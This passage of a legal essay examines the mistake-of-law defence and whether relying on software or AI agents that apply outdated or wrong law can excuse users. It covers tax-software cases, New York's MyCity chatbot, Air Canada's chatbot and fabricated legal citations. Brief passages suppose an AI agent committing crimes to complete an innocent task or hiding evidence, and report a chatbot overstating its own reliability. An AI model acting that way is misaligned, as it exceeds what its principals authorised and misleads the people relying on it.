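In a later decision that HuffPost quotes, the Delaware court set four requirements for the mistake-of-law defense. The defendant must have made a diligent effort to find out whether the criminal law applied to his conduct, by means at least as suitable as any the legal system offers. He must have concluded in good faith that it did not apply, and relied on that conclusion in good faith. The conduct itself must also be neither immoral nor antisocial.

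The *2024 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2024) repeat the Model Penal Code's two defences and add one for a person who diligently pursues all available means of finding out what the law requires. He must honestly conclude that his conduct is legal, in circumstances where a prudent and law-abiding person would also conclude this. The defendant must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the Code's.

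Relying on a lawyer's advice has not excused companies in European competition cases either. In *Schenker* (2013), Austrian freight forwarders had agreed on prices after a law firm told them this was allowed. The European Court of Justice held that a lawyer's advice could not exempt a company from a fine.

### Unavoidable mistakes in German law

German law bases the excuse on whether the defendant was to blame and doesn't limit it to people who relied on official sources. Under section 17 of the Criminal Code, a person who doesn't realize that he is doing wrong acts without guilt if he could not have avoided the mistake. If he could have avoided it, he is guilty, but the court may reduce the sentence. Article 21 of Switzerland's criminal code is much the same, except that the court must reduce the sentence. The German rule goes back to a 1952 decision of the Federal Court of Justice about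 a lawyer who threatened to drop a client's defence unless she paid his fee.

Courts require a defendant to consider whether his conduct is lawful and to ask someone if he has any reason to doubt it. Advice can make his mistake unavoidable if the adviser is competent, has no interest in the answer, and knows and has carefully examined the facts. An opinion that a client ordered to shield himself from blame doesn't qualify, and neither, as a rule, does a hasty answer to a difficult question. The adviser need not always be a lawyer. German writers also discuss tax advisers, civil servants and the staff of trade associations.

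Courts sometimes also excuse a person who asked nobody for advice. Hefendehl's lecture notes, *Bewusstsein der Rechtswidrigkeit und Verbotsirrtum*, describe the case of a doctor who circumcised a boy for religious reasons with the parents' consent. In 2012 the Cologne Regional Court decided that this was a criminal assault but acquitted the doctor. The court did not hold his failure to take legal advice against him, because the question was so unsettled that an expert could not have given him a clear answer.

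The Cologne decision shows how section 17 would apply to a defendant who relied on outdated law. The court asks what a proper inquiry would have revealed. If the legislature published a ban before it took effect, an inquiry would nearly always have revealed it. The defendant's mistake was then avoidable, and he can at most hope for a lower sentence. If the official sources still showed the old text and would have misled a competent lawyer, he has a much stronger case that his mistake was unavoidable.

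### Officially induced error in Canada

Canada's version of the defence, "officially induced error", resembles the American one but spells out what the defendant must have done. In *Lévis (City) v. Tétreault* (2006), the Supreme Court of Canada confirmed that he must prove six things:

1. He made an error of law, or of mixed law and fact.
2. He considered the legal consequences of his actions.
3. The advice came from an appropriate official.
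4. The advice was reasonable.
5. The advice was erroneous.
6. He relied on it in committing the act.

The case involved a company whose vehicle was on the road with an expired registration. An employee of Quebec's vehicle authority had told the company to expect a renewal notice about 60 days before the expiry date. The authority sent one but left the apartment number off the address, and the post office returned it. The company lost because the employee had described an administrative practice without giving advice about the duty to pay on time, and the company had never asked about that duty. A second defendant, Tétreault, had been driving without a valid licence while he waited for a similar notice. The court rejected his argument that he had been diligent, because he had done nothing to find out what he owed. It held that citizens must take active steps to learn their obligations and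 that passive ignorance is no defence.

In 2013, a court accepted the defence of a Newfoundland fisherman who had relied on an official's answer. OHS Insider reports that he asked a fisheries department official whether the department would enforce the snow crab catch limits in his licence. The official said no, which had been the department's policy for several years. New managers then began to enforce the limits, and the department charged him. His defence succeeded because he had asked the right official and received an answer that was reasonable at the time. Of these cases, this is perhaps the closest to excusing someone for relying on outdated information, although only the enforcement policy had changed and the limits had been in the licence all along.

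Canadian courts have kept the defence narrow. The Supreme Court of Canada (2017) said that judges must decide objectively whether the advice was reasonable and came from an appropriate official, so the defendant's own trust in the adviser is not enough. A Quebec judge refused to extend the defence to a man who had relied on a knowledgeable friend, partly because this would affect every kind of regulatory offence.

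### Relying on an AI agent

Little scholarship seems to address whether advice from an AI agent can excuse its user, and the courts have not yet given a clear answer. Busch's comparative monograph *Rechtsauskunft und strafrechtlicher Verantwortungsausschluss* examines legal advice as a ground for excluding criminal responsibility, but the established tests all developed around human advisers, so whether they apply to an AI agent is open to argument.

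A private company's model is not an official source, because no law makes Anthropic or OpenAI responsible for interpreting a statute. Its statements therefore fail the American and Canadian tests, however accurate the model usually is. (A chatbot run by a public authority raises a harder question.) But an agent can pass on an official statement. Suppose it finds a regulator's guidance saying that the shop's product is legal and quotes it to the shopkeeper, and a court later rejects the guidance. The shopkeeper relied on the regulator, so it shouldn't matter whether software or a librarian found the page. A record of which page the agent retrieved, and when, would help him prove that he relied on the guidance.

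The argument gets weaker as the agent departs from the official's own words. If it paraphrases the guidance incorrectly, the shopkeeper has relied on a statement the official never made. If it answers from memory, there may be no identifiable official statement. A deployer can help keep this defence available by having the agent quote official sources and keep the quotations.

Whether an agent can be a competent adviser matters mainly in Germany, Delaware and New Jersey. The argument that it can is strongest under German law, which doesn't require the adviser to be a lawyer. Independence might not be a serious obstacle for a general-purpose assistant with no stake in the user's decision, but a shop's own agent plainly has a stake when it assures a customer that a product is legal. Competence is harder to show. In the German experiments, accuracy on recently amended law depended heavily on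 whether the model had date-filtered retrieval. A lay user generally can't tell whether his system has it, and even the better results would be poor for a lawyer asked about a criminal ban.

A user in Delaware would have to show that asking an agent was at least as suitable as any other means of learning the law, even though he could have called a lawyer or the regulator. New Jersey would require him to have pursued "all" available means. In either state he could still use an agent as part of a wider search, and an agent that led him to a lawyer or an official source could help prove his diligence. Relying on an agent alone would probably fail both tests today. That could change if agents became clearly more reliable than the lawyers most people can afford, because a prudent person would then consult an agent first.

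All of these tests assume that a person wonders about the law, gets an answer and then acts on it, which creates a further difficulty that greater accuracy would not remove. The shopkeeper let the agent run the shop, and the question of a ban never came up. He can hardly show that he considered the legal consequences of the sale, as Canadian law requires, or that he relied on a statement about the law. He is in much the same position as the Quebec company that waited for a notice. The landlord at least delegated a specific legal question, but his dispute is civil.

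It also matters whether the person received the advice before acting. Straight Arrow's *ChatGPT told him he wouldn't face charges. Then came the arrest warrant* describes a man who was assured by ChatGPT that his case had no victim. His lawyer told him that there was one and that the police had a warrant for his arrest. He seems to have asked about charges only after the events in question. If so, even a correct test for AI advice could not have helped him, because he had not acted on the answer.

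A developer's warning about the knowledge cutoff makes no difference under the American official-reliance defence, because the source is not official, but it matters where private advice can count. If a user has read that his model has no information from after January 2026, asks it that December whether a sale is legal, and gets an outdated answer, he was warned of that exact risk. In Germany the warning would be a reason to make further inquiries, and a mistake that he could have cleared up by making them is avoidable.

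However, a warning shouldn't make all reliance unreasonable. It gives little reason to doubt a rule that has stood for fifty years, and people stop reading a notice that appears under every answer. If the agent then reports that it has checked the official database and that the text is current as of today, the user has some reason to think the warning no longer applies. His position would be stronger if he opened the link to the database, and if the database was wrong, he could then say that the state had misled him.

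## Reported cases in which software supplied the wrong law

American taxpayers have blamed software for errors in their returns since at least 2000. Most of that software follows fixed rules that programmers wrote, so it is very different from an AI agent. But the taxpayers make the same argument the shopkeeper would, that they trusted a product to get the law right. The US Tax Court has heard this argument many times and usually rejected it.

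### Tax software

Someone who underpays tax owes the missing amount with interest, whatever caused the error. The disputes are about a further penalty of 20% of the underpayment, which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can impose for negligence or for a substantial understatement. (An understatement of income tax is substantial if it exceeds both $5,000 and 10% of the correct tax.)

The taxpayer escapes the penalty if he had reasonable cause for the error and acted in good faith, which courts decide case by case. Special Trial Judge Armen (2011) wrote in *Olsen v. Commissioner* that the most important factor is generally how much effort the taxpayer made to work out what he owed. Gray Reed's *Tax Court Ruling Could Impact AI Software Tax Reporting* (2025) adds that, under the regulations, an honest misunderstanding of the law can be reasonable cause, as can reliance on a qualified adviser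 such as an accountant. This standard is much more lenient than the criminal rule, under which most American courts won't excuse a defendant who followed a lawyer's wrong advice.

Relying on a program does not count the way relying on an accountant does. According to a commentary on JD Supra, the Tax Court has repeatedly refused to accept reliance on tax software as an excuse. Since *Bunney v. Commissioner* in 2000, the court has usually answered that a program is only as good as the information someone enters.

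The reply is fair when the taxpayer typed something wrong or overlooked an absurd result. Procedurally Taxing's *Honest mistakes happen but a two million dollar difference in mortgage interest* describes a couple who had paid $21,201.25 in mortgage interest. They said their program did not accept cents and so recorded a deduction of $2,120,125. They lost because they had not checked the return. In a 2010 case, the U.S. Tax Court accepted that a couple had made their errors in good faith but still did not excuse the couple, who had neither consulted a professional nor looked at the IRS website.

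A dispute about a tax credit that Congress had only recently created came closer to the problem of changing law. Two people in Nevada sold their home on 27 April 2006 and bought a property with two houses on it on 17 March 2009. Each claimed an $8,000 credit for first-time buyers. The credit excluded anyone who had owned a main home in the previous three years, so they had bought about six weeks too early to qualify. They blamed TurboTax, which they had used to claim the credit. Judge Kroupa (2012), in *Morales v. Commissioner*, upheld a penalty of $1,600 for each of them. They had not shown the court the program's questions or what they had entered, and nothing proved a "programming flaw or instructional error". The judge also thought it unlikely that TurboTax would produce a result contrary to the tax code if used as instructed.

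Under that reasoning, a taxpayer who could prove that a program had applied a repealed rule to correct figures would have a much better case than the Nevada buyers. He would still have to overcome the assumption that the software normally gets the law right. That assumption is sensible for a program that its maker revises every tax year, but much less so for a language model that answers from memory.

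Kurt Olsen is the best-known taxpayer to have won. He was a patent attorney whose wife had received interest from her mother's estate, reported on a form the couple had never seen. He bought a more sophisticated version of his tax program to deal with it and entered the trust's name and tax number correctly, but a typing error kept the amount of the interest off the return. He reviewed the return with the program's checking features and missed the mistake. Judge Armen cancelled the $1,859 penalty because the mistake was isolated and Olsen had plainly tried to get the return right.

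Marr, in *You're Only as Good as Your Tax Software*, calls Olsen the first taxpayer to succeed with the "TurboTax Defense", and the article's subtitle describes the court's approval as wrongful. The name is misleading because the program made no error, and the court excused a typing error by a careful man. Olsen also may not have been the first, since the court had already found in 2007 that a taxpayer named Thompson acted reasonably in obtaining software to help with his return. The Olsen opinion is not a precedent for other cases.

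American businesses must file a form when they receive more than $10,000 in cash. The Arizona company in *Dealers Auto Auction of Southwest LLC v. Commissioner*, decided in 2025, had failed to do so in an earlier year and bought specialized software to prevent a repeat. It still missed some of the forms, and the IRS imposed $118,140 in penalties. The IRS argued that a software failure can never be reasonable cause. According to Gray Reed, the court rejected that "blanket assertion" but upheld the penalties because the company could not prove that the software was to blame. The company had no evidence about how it installed the program or trained anyone to use it. It also could not explain why a drop from 212 forms in 2014 to 116 in 2016 had seemed reasonable.

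If a court treated the shopkeeper's agent the same way, the shopkeeper would need to show how he had set it up, who checked its work, and what he did when something looked odd. Many small businesses that use agents probably couldn't show this.

No one in these cases proved that the program itself contained outdated law. Mock and Shurtz, in *The TurboTax Defense*, argue that the courts have missed an opportunity to clarify when a taxpayer may justifiably rely on software, and that the Treasury should write rules on it. The lack of clear rules matters more with AI agents, because the court's usual reply assumes that a person types in the figures, whereas an agent can read the user's bank statements and fill in the return itself, leaving the user little to get wrong. The agent's log could also supply the evidence that was missing in the Nevada case, but it could just as easily show that the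 user had dismissed a warning.

Gray Reed leaves open whether a taxpayer can still rely on an accountant who used AI. The taxpayer probably should be able to, as long as he doesn't know that the accountant has stopped checking the AI's answers, because he is still relying on the accountant's judgement.

### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. It ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised "trusted information" from more than 2,000 web pages. Journalists tested it the following spring. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that the chatbot wrongly said employers could take their workers' tips, landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, and shops could refuse cash. Landlords can refuse vouchers only in rare circumstances.

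The answer about cash would have been correct before 19 November 2020, when a city law began requiring shops to accept it. The chatbot launched nearly three years later. It may have drawn on old text, but the wrong answer doesn't prove that it did. None of the reports links the error about tips to a change in the law, so the chatbot evidently got some settled rules wrong too.

Entrepreneur's *New York's AI Chatbot Keeps Getting Facts Wrong* has clearer evidence of outdated law. About six months after the launch, the magazine asked the chatbot for the city's minimum wage. It answered $15 an hour, which was correct until the end of 2023, but the minimum had since risen to $16. The chatbot also said that a business need not post an item's total price, including any credit-card surcharge, before checkout, although legislation requiring this had taken effect that February. Two answers are a very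 small sample, but both are what one would expect from a system using the previous year's rules.

The city responded mainly with warnings. An early notice had included a warning that the chatbot might occasionally produce incorrect content. After the first news reports, the city told visitors not to treat its answers as legal or professional advice and to check them against the links provided. But when The Markup asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes.

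The city also improved some answers and apparently restricted the questions that the chatbot would accept. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable". The city had taken it down by 4 February 2026. None of the reports identifies a business that was fined for following the chatbot's advice. The known cost fell on the city, which had reportedly spent nearly $600,000 building the chatbot's foundations.

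### The IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant

The IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant is a simpler tool that asks the user a fixed series of questions and follows a decision tree to an answer that staff wrote in advance. *Exceptional Cases* (Cauble 2025) discusses an example from a book by the law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky. A recent graduate with a job at a large company asks whether she can deduct the cost of a business degree. The first part of the answer suggests that she can. Further down, it adds that employees can no longer deduct educational expenses under the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017. The IRS had updated the tool by adding the new rule to an answer built around the old one, so a user who stopped reading early would learn only the outdated law.

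Other government tools are sometimes updated even less. At a book event, Osofsky explained that typically just two or three people in an agency build and maintain a tool that millions of people will consult (UNC School of Law, *Automated Government Systems Help Millions Access Legal Guidance, but Accuracy Concerns Remain*, 2025). The lawyers who write the agency's guidance often know little about the tool. The technical team doesn't always hear when a statute changes, so users sometimes get guidance based on the old version. Agencies mostly measure user satisfaction, which wouldn't reveal the problem.

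Users can't easily spot a change either. Blank and Osofsky (2023) found that the IRS did not announce changes to the assistant's questions or answers. Some officials at the agencies they studied believed that users did not really rely on such tools, or that the answers could not be wrong because staff had vetted them.

A taxpayer who relies on the assistant bears most of the risk. The graduate isn't entitled to the deduction even if she paid for the degree because of the answer. If she claims it, the IRS can disallow it and may add a penalty. Blank and Osofsky note that the assistant carries a notice that its answers are not "written advice". They found no warning that the answers don't bind the IRS, or that taxpayers can't use them for certain penalty defences, such as having a "reasonable basis" for a position.

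She could still argue reasonable cause and good faith, a separate test that depends on all the circumstances. Cauble argues that reliance on informal guidance can count as one of those circumstances. It isn't enough by itself, and the Tax Court rejected a lawyer's claim that he had relied on the instructions to a tax form. The IRS's manual also allows relief for people who relied on wrong oral advice from the agency. A taxpayer who phoned the IRS might therefore have a clearer route to relief than one who typed the same question into its website, and that difference is hard to justify.

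Some errors cost the user money even though she faces no penalty. In another of Blank and Osofsky's examples, the assistant leads a student with a swimming scholarship to pay tax on it when she may not have to. If she discovers this too late to amend her return, her reliance on the assistant won't get her more time. An agent that missed a new tax relief could harm its user in the same way, and no version of the mistake-of-law defence would help, because she hasn't broken any law.

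### Whether a government chatbot's answer is an official statement

The official-reliance defence applies to criminal charges, and a shop that refuses cash will usually face a civil penalty. But some of the rules people ask government tools about carry criminal penalties, and a defendant might one day offer a screenshot of a tool's answer to support the defence.

American agencies generally take the position that users cannot rely on these tools, according to *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022), a set of recommendations from ACUS, the federal body that advises agencies on their procedures. Courts have supported the agencies in tax disputes, where an inaccurate IRS publication doesn't change what a person owes. But a statement that doesn't bind the government may still excuse someone from punishment. The chemical company on the Monongahela River was entitled to argue that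 it had relied on the Army Corps of Engineers' regulations, even though they misstated the law.

How a tool produces its answers should matter to the defence. Cauble observes that the IRS can foresee every combination of replies a user might select in the assistant, and what the tool will then display. It therefore resembles a published leaflet more than a conversation. When officials insist that staff vetted every answer, they strengthen the case for treating each one as the agency's own statement. With a generative chatbot such as MyCity, no official may have seen the answer before the user did. A prosecutor could argue that there was no official interpretation. The defendant could reply that the city chose to answer the public's questions this way and shouldn't punish people for believing the answers. That reply seems stronger under the constitutional defence than under the Model Penal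 Code's list of sources.

A MyCity user would also have trouble showing that the advice came from a body responsible for the law in question. The city's small-business department promoted the chatbot, but other bodies are responsible for many of the rules it covered. The state, for example, is responsible for the minimum wage. The later warnings would make reliance harder to defend, although the chatbot's assurance about professional advice would help anyone who had saved it. A user probably had a respectable argument in late 2023 but a weak one after the city added the prominent warning.

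The user would also need a record of the answer, since the chatbot could answer the same question differently. ACUS recommended that agencies provide a dated transcript, update their tools promptly and display the date of the last update. Blank and Osofsky had wanted agencies to protect users from penalties when they reasonably relied on wrong answers. ACUS instead asked agencies only to consider whether good-faith reliance should be a defence, and to announce their position prominently.

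### Company chatbots and AI search summaries

In March 2024, New York's small-business commissioner told an audience about a case in which Air Canada's chatbot had given a customer wrong information, and said, "That can't happen to government." The first reports on MyCity appeared about a week later.

PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes how an airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline did not offer the discount retroactively and refused to pay. It argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, which a member of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called "a remarkable submission". In February 2024 the tribunal ordered the airline to pay Moffatt.

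Air Canada's chatbot had misstated the airline's own policy, not the law, and nothing suggests that the policy had recently changed. This makes the case easier to decide than one about outdated law. Air Canada knew its policy better than anyone, while a shop whose chatbot misstates a customer's right to a refund could argue that the statute is public. I doubt that this argument would succeed, because few customers have the statute in front of them when they ask a question. But the tribunal did not have to decide that point, and its decision doesn't mean that every wrong statement of law by a chatbot creates a right to compensation.

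German courts have gone further in treating AI output as the company's own statement. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich issued an interim injunction (a temporary order before a full trial) against false claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear in its search results. The claims linked a publishing house to subscription scams.

*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains why the Munich court's reasoning was new. German law had treated search engines as only indirectly responsible for the pages they list, so they became liable once someone notified them of an obvious violation. The court held Google directly liable because an overview combines its sources into a new text and can contain claims that appear in none of them. Search engines had been exempt from broad duties to monitor their results because the internet would be unusable without search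 engines. The court thought people don't need overviews in the same way, since the links already make the web navigable. It also rejected the argument that readers should have checked the answer.

In June, Google was preparing to appeal the Munich ruling (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). Another regional court, in Aachen, later issued an interim ban. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that Google's AI Mode had attributed another professor's suspension and criminal conviction to a doctor. He asked Google to remove the text on the day he learned of it, and his lawyer sent a formal warning in September, but neither worked. He would therefore have had a strong case even under the older rule that requires notice.

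Vetrugno concludes that companies are now answerable for whatever their generative systems tell the public, which goes further than the decisions do. The Munich and Aachen orders are interim and protect people and companies from false statements about themselves. A reader who follows a summary of a repealed law is in a different position, because the false statement isn't about him and harms him only if he acts on it. A May 2026 judgment of the Higher Regional Court in Hamm may be more relevant, since it rests on unfair-competition law, which also covers businesses that mislead consumers. The Federal Court of Justice can now review that judgment on appeal.

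The Munich court's reasoning on whether a reader should have checked an AI answer still helps the tenant. A company that presents such an answer as complete may struggle to argue later that the reader should have looked elsewhere. But the court relied on the absence of a visible warning, and many chatbots now display one.

### Lawyers who misunderstood their tools

Professionals also rely on software for the law, with less excuse. On 7 August 2026, lawyers for a California homeowner suing State Farm told a Los Angeles court that they could not find cases the insurer had cited. According to Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, Jacquelene Robinson, one of State Farm's outside lawyers, then reviewed the filings and reported seven nonexistent cases across eight of the filings. Some of the real cases were cited with wrong names or invented quotations.

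Robinson had used Irys, a product made for legal work. She said she had mistakenly believed that it was connected to her firm's subscription to Westlaw, a long-established legal database, and that it checked citations internally. Like the shopkeeper who falsely believes that his agent works from current rules, she was wrong about the law because she was wrong about a product. But checking authorities is part of a lawyer's job, and California's State Bar holds lawyers responsible for understanding the tools they use.

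These cases were invented, not outdated, and a tool that catches invented cases may miss outdated ones. Brinsa notes that a "citation check" can mean confirming that a case exists, that a quotation is accurate, or that the decision is still good law. Only the last check would catch an overruled precedent. Irys now advertises a separate function that checks whether a case exists, whether its citation is accurate and whether it is still good law, but a lawyer has to know that the function is separate and use it. The same applies to anyone who buys an agent because its description mentions "verified" legal sources.

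The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions that confirm the use of invented authorities. It had 116 entries on 25 May 2025 and 168 by 3 July, according to the software developer Simon Willison. In one of these cases, a trial judge issued an order based on fake cases before an appeal court intervened. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, whom Willison quotes, found that people without lawyers accounted for most of the American cases. They have the best claim to sympathy, since many can't afford to have anyone check the answer. But a court can't apply a precedent that doesn't exist, however reasonable it was to believe in it, so their reliance on AI can affect only the sanction.

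### Why these cases are a poor guide to frequency

None of these decisions involves an AI agent that independently applied a rule the legislature had already changed. The closest reported examples of outdated law from a language model are MyCity's answers on the minimum wage and surcharges, which came from journalists' tests. The journalists were looking for faults and tried only a few questions, so their results don't show how often MyCity was wrong.

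Charlotin's database can't supply one either. Invented cases are easy to catch because the other side searches for them and finds nothing. An overruled case is real, so a search will find it. If a lawyer cites one that an AI tool suggested, the opponent will say that it is no longer good law and the judge will probably treat the citation as a weak argument, so nobody has a reason to ask whether software was involved. We could therefore learn almost nothing about outdated-law errors from the database, even if it grows quickly.

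Tax errors are even less likely to appear in reported cases. According to figures Cauble cites, the IRS audited 1% of returns for the 2017 tax year that claimed the earned income tax credit, a benefit for lower-paid workers, and 0.3% of other returns. If audits were random, they would catch at most 0.3% of the deductions based on outdated law in the second group. The true share is probably higher, because audits aren't random and the IRS also finds errors by matching documents. But most taxpayers who receive a penalty of $1,600 won't challenge it in court, and those who do may not be able to prove what the program told them.

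Errors against the user's own interest are the least likely to appear in reported cases. As Blank and Osofsky point out, a person who fails to claim a benefit usually never hears from the government about it. Neither the tenant who moves out after an outdated letter nor the student who overpays her tax has reason to sue, because neither knows that anything went wrong.

Even if the tenant did sue, the judgment might not mention the agent. The court would treat the letter as the landlord's own, hold that an email was enough, and decide the case without asking why he had thought otherwise. Agents could therefore make many such errors before any reported case showed that an agent was involved.

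## Legal theory on whose mistake an AI agent's mistake is

The landlord had not thought about whether an email was enough. He told his AI agent to deal with the tenant, and the agent applied the old version of section 574b. A mistake of law can excuse a defendant because he held a false belief. Here only the software held anything like a belief, and software is not a legal person that a court could punish or excuse.

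Lawyers have four main ways of dealing with an AI agent's legal mistake. A court can look only at what the people involved knew, treat the agent's knowledge as its principal's, or ask what the programmers knew. A legislature could also give the agent legal duties of its own. The choice makes no difference to whether the tenant's objection was valid. It matters more to the shopkeeper, whose position depends on the wording of the ban, which could be an ordinary ban or a willfulness ban. An ordinary ban punishes anyone who knowingly sells the product, even if he doesn't know that selling it is illegal. A willfulness ban, which resembles the tax offences in *Cheek*, punishes only a seller who knows about the prohibition.

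### The agent as a tool

The simplest answer, and roughly the present law, is that the agent is a tool, so only human knowledge counts. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI systems are not currently legal actors with rights and duties. The American Law Institute's commentary on agency law describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) cites the law professor Jack Balkin, who compares algorithms to the golem, a clay figure that a rabbi brings to life in Jewish legend. In Balkin's view, people who criticize an algorithm are really criticizing the rabbi, meaning those who programmed it, collected its data and put it to use.

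On this view, the landlord wrote the letter and the shopkeeper's ignorance is his own. The shopkeeper is guilty under the ordinary ban but not under the one that requires willfulness, because he had never heard of the ban. The agent's outdated knowledge explains why he broke the law, but his legal position is the same as if he had used an old reference book.

The tool view works less well when the agent makes decisions that its owner never hears about, because the more an owner leaves to his agent, the harder he is to convict. Suppose the shop's agent also chooses the stock and adds the banned product by itself. Even under the ordinary ban, the prosecution would have to prove that the shopkeeper knew his shop was selling it. He didn't know, so the court would acquit him without considering mistake of law.

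Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) describes a related problem called the "responsibility gap". An agent may behave much worse than the person who gave it an innocent task, for example by committing crimes to complete it, and holding that person fully responsible would then seem unjust.

### Imputing the agent's knowledge to its principal

Courts faced this problem with companies long before AI, because a company knows things only through the people who work for it. They solve it by imputation, which treats what an agent or employee knows as known to the principal. Under the American rule, a fact is imputed if it matters to the agent's duties and the agent knew it or had reason to know it.

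Courts sometimes combine what several employees know and attribute it to their employer. In 1987, a federal appeals court upheld the Bank of New England's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals. The court accepted that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement and a colleague knew another part, the bank knew both. The case is especially relevant here because the court attributed knowledge of the law to the bank, as well as knowledge of facts.

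These rules were made for human agents, but some participants in the Cambridge workshop thought courts could adapt the law on employers and companies to AI. That could change the result under the willfulness ban. Suppose the shop's agent retrieved the regulator's notice of the ban the night before the sale and sold the product anyway. The shopkeeper never saw the notice, so he is not guilty on the tool view. If the shop is a company and the court imputes the agent's knowledge to it, the company could be guilty. (Criminal courts rarely impute one individual's knowledge to another, so a shopkeeper who trades in his own name would probably still be safe.)

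An agent's ignorance isn't imputed to the principal the way the agent's knowledge is. Imputation only adds to what the principal is treated as knowing, so a shopkeeper who has read about the ban can't plead that his agent hadn't heard of it. If neither of them knew, the shopkeeper's defence depends only on his own ignorance.

An AI agent's reliance on an official source should arguably count as the company's own. Suppose the company's agent checks the regulator's website, finds a wrong statement that the product is legal, and lists it without any person seeing the page. If a compliance officer had read the page, the company would have a good argument for the official-reliance defence. If courts attribute what software reads to the company when that hurts the company, it seems fair to do the same when it helps. A prosecutor could reply that the defence exists for people who tried to obey the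 law, and that nobody at the company had tried.

Courts would also have to decide when an agent counts as knowing something. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an agent might count as knowing any information it received while working, and perhaps information that its training data repeated often. They compare this with the rule that a company has notice of what is in its own records. The regulator's notice would easily qualify. It is harder to say whether a model knows the new section 574b if its training data included a few pages about the amendment but it still answers from the old text. The models in the Chinese Civil Code experiments mostly failed to apply an old law that they could recognize. A court would be unlikely to treat a person as ignorant of a rule that he could identify when asked.

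A drawback of imputing an agent's knowledge to the shop that uses it is that there is less knowledge to impute if the agent never looks for changes in the law. Courts can treat someone who deliberately avoids finding out as if he knew, but this doesn't cover an owner who never thought to turn on the search tool.

### Asking what the programmers knew

The best-known decision on the programmers' knowledge is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a dispute about trades between computer programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 it changed some passwords and failed to update the program that placed most of the standing orders to buy and sell, so the exchange began to run out of orders. Its software then calculated that two customers who traded with borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, might be unable to repay their loans, and automatically bought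 ether for them at the best price on offer.

That offer came from a trading firm, B2C2, whose software offered to sell ether at about 10 bitcoin each when the market price was about 0.04. In thirteen trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the buyers had made a mistake, so it had to show that B2C2 either knew of the mistake or should have known of it and had behaved unconscionably. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. The majority held that a court should look at the programmer's state of mind from the time he wrote the program until the contract was made. It asked whether he knew or should have known that only a mistaken buyer would accept such a price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. B2C2's director,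 Maxime Boonen, had set the price mainly to protect the firm and keep its software running when the exchange had too few orders, so the contracts stood.

Judge Jonathan Mance dissented, writing that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". His test was what a reasonable trader who knew what was happening would have thought. Boonen had answered that question the morning after the trades, when he emailed Quoine under the heading "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance's test seems better suited to AI agents, because it doesn't depend on whether anyone foresaw the error.

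The case was about contracts and a mistake about how the exchange would work, so it doesn't settle anything about mistake of law. The majority also limited its reasoning to deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. Boonen chose the price of 10 himself, but nobody at the company that developed the landlord's model chose the rule that a tenant must sign his objection by hand. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for cases where a computer could be said to have "a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* addresses such systems when they operate without human supervision.

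It would be strange if "programmer" meant the developer, since the shopkeeper could then be guilty of a willful violation because a stranger at the developer had read about the ban. The deployer is a better candidate, because it writes the agent's instructions, chooses its tools and can stop it. The Singapore Court of Appeal allowed for this reading by also considering what the person running a program learns before the contract. On that reasoning, a shopkeeper who hears about the ban on the tenth and leaves the agent running until the fifteenth has the knowledge that a willful violation requires. The tool view leads to the same result.

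The programmer test could matter more to the tenant. Suppose he believes the landlord's letter and signs an agreement to leave for a small payment. German law has its own rules on such agreements, but under the Singapore majority's approach he would have to show that whoever set up the agent knew, or should have known, that tenants would sign only by mistake. An ordinary landlord would not have known this. A property manager who noticed that tenants were moving out because of the letters, and left the agent running for that reason, would be in a much worse position. Under Mance's test, the tenant could probably escape the agreement in either case, since a reasonable landlord who knew the current law would see at once why he had signed. A victim's mistake of law can therefore change the outcome of a civil case.

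### Giving the agent legal duties of its own

O'Keefe and colleagues propose a larger change. They argue that the law should require AI agents in high-stakes roles, especially in government, to be "law-following", meaning that they refuse illegal actions even when their principals order them. Such an agent would become a "legal actor". The law would impose duties on it and treat its actions as the agent's own, without necessarily giving it rights. The law already separates rights from duties for young children, who have rights but few duties.

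O'Keefe and colleagues reply to the tool view that we blame the stabber and not the knife, but if a knife could detect that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. Their proposal is mainly about future agents that can do any computer task as well as a human expert. They are unsure how far it should extend beyond government, so it might never cover the landlord's agent or the shop's agent.

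An agent can refuse illegal orders only if it can work out what the law is, and asking a human lawyer every time would make it much less useful. O'Keefe and colleagues point to models' progress in legal reasoning. On the LegalBench benchmark, GPT-4 correctly applied legal rules to facts 82.2% of the time but correctly recalled the rules only 59.2% of the time. Those figures date from 2023 and newer models do better, but the gap shows why a model that reasons well about law can still rely on outdated law. O'Keefe and colleagues expect future agents to search for the applicable law and follow changes to it.

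When the law is unclear, an agent might predict how a court would decide. O'Keefe and colleagues add that it must not count on bribing the judge, hiding evidence or getting a pardon. This ties the agent to a recognized authority, but it doesn't help if the agent has missed an amendment. The landlord's agent, for example, would confidently predict that a court would reject the email.

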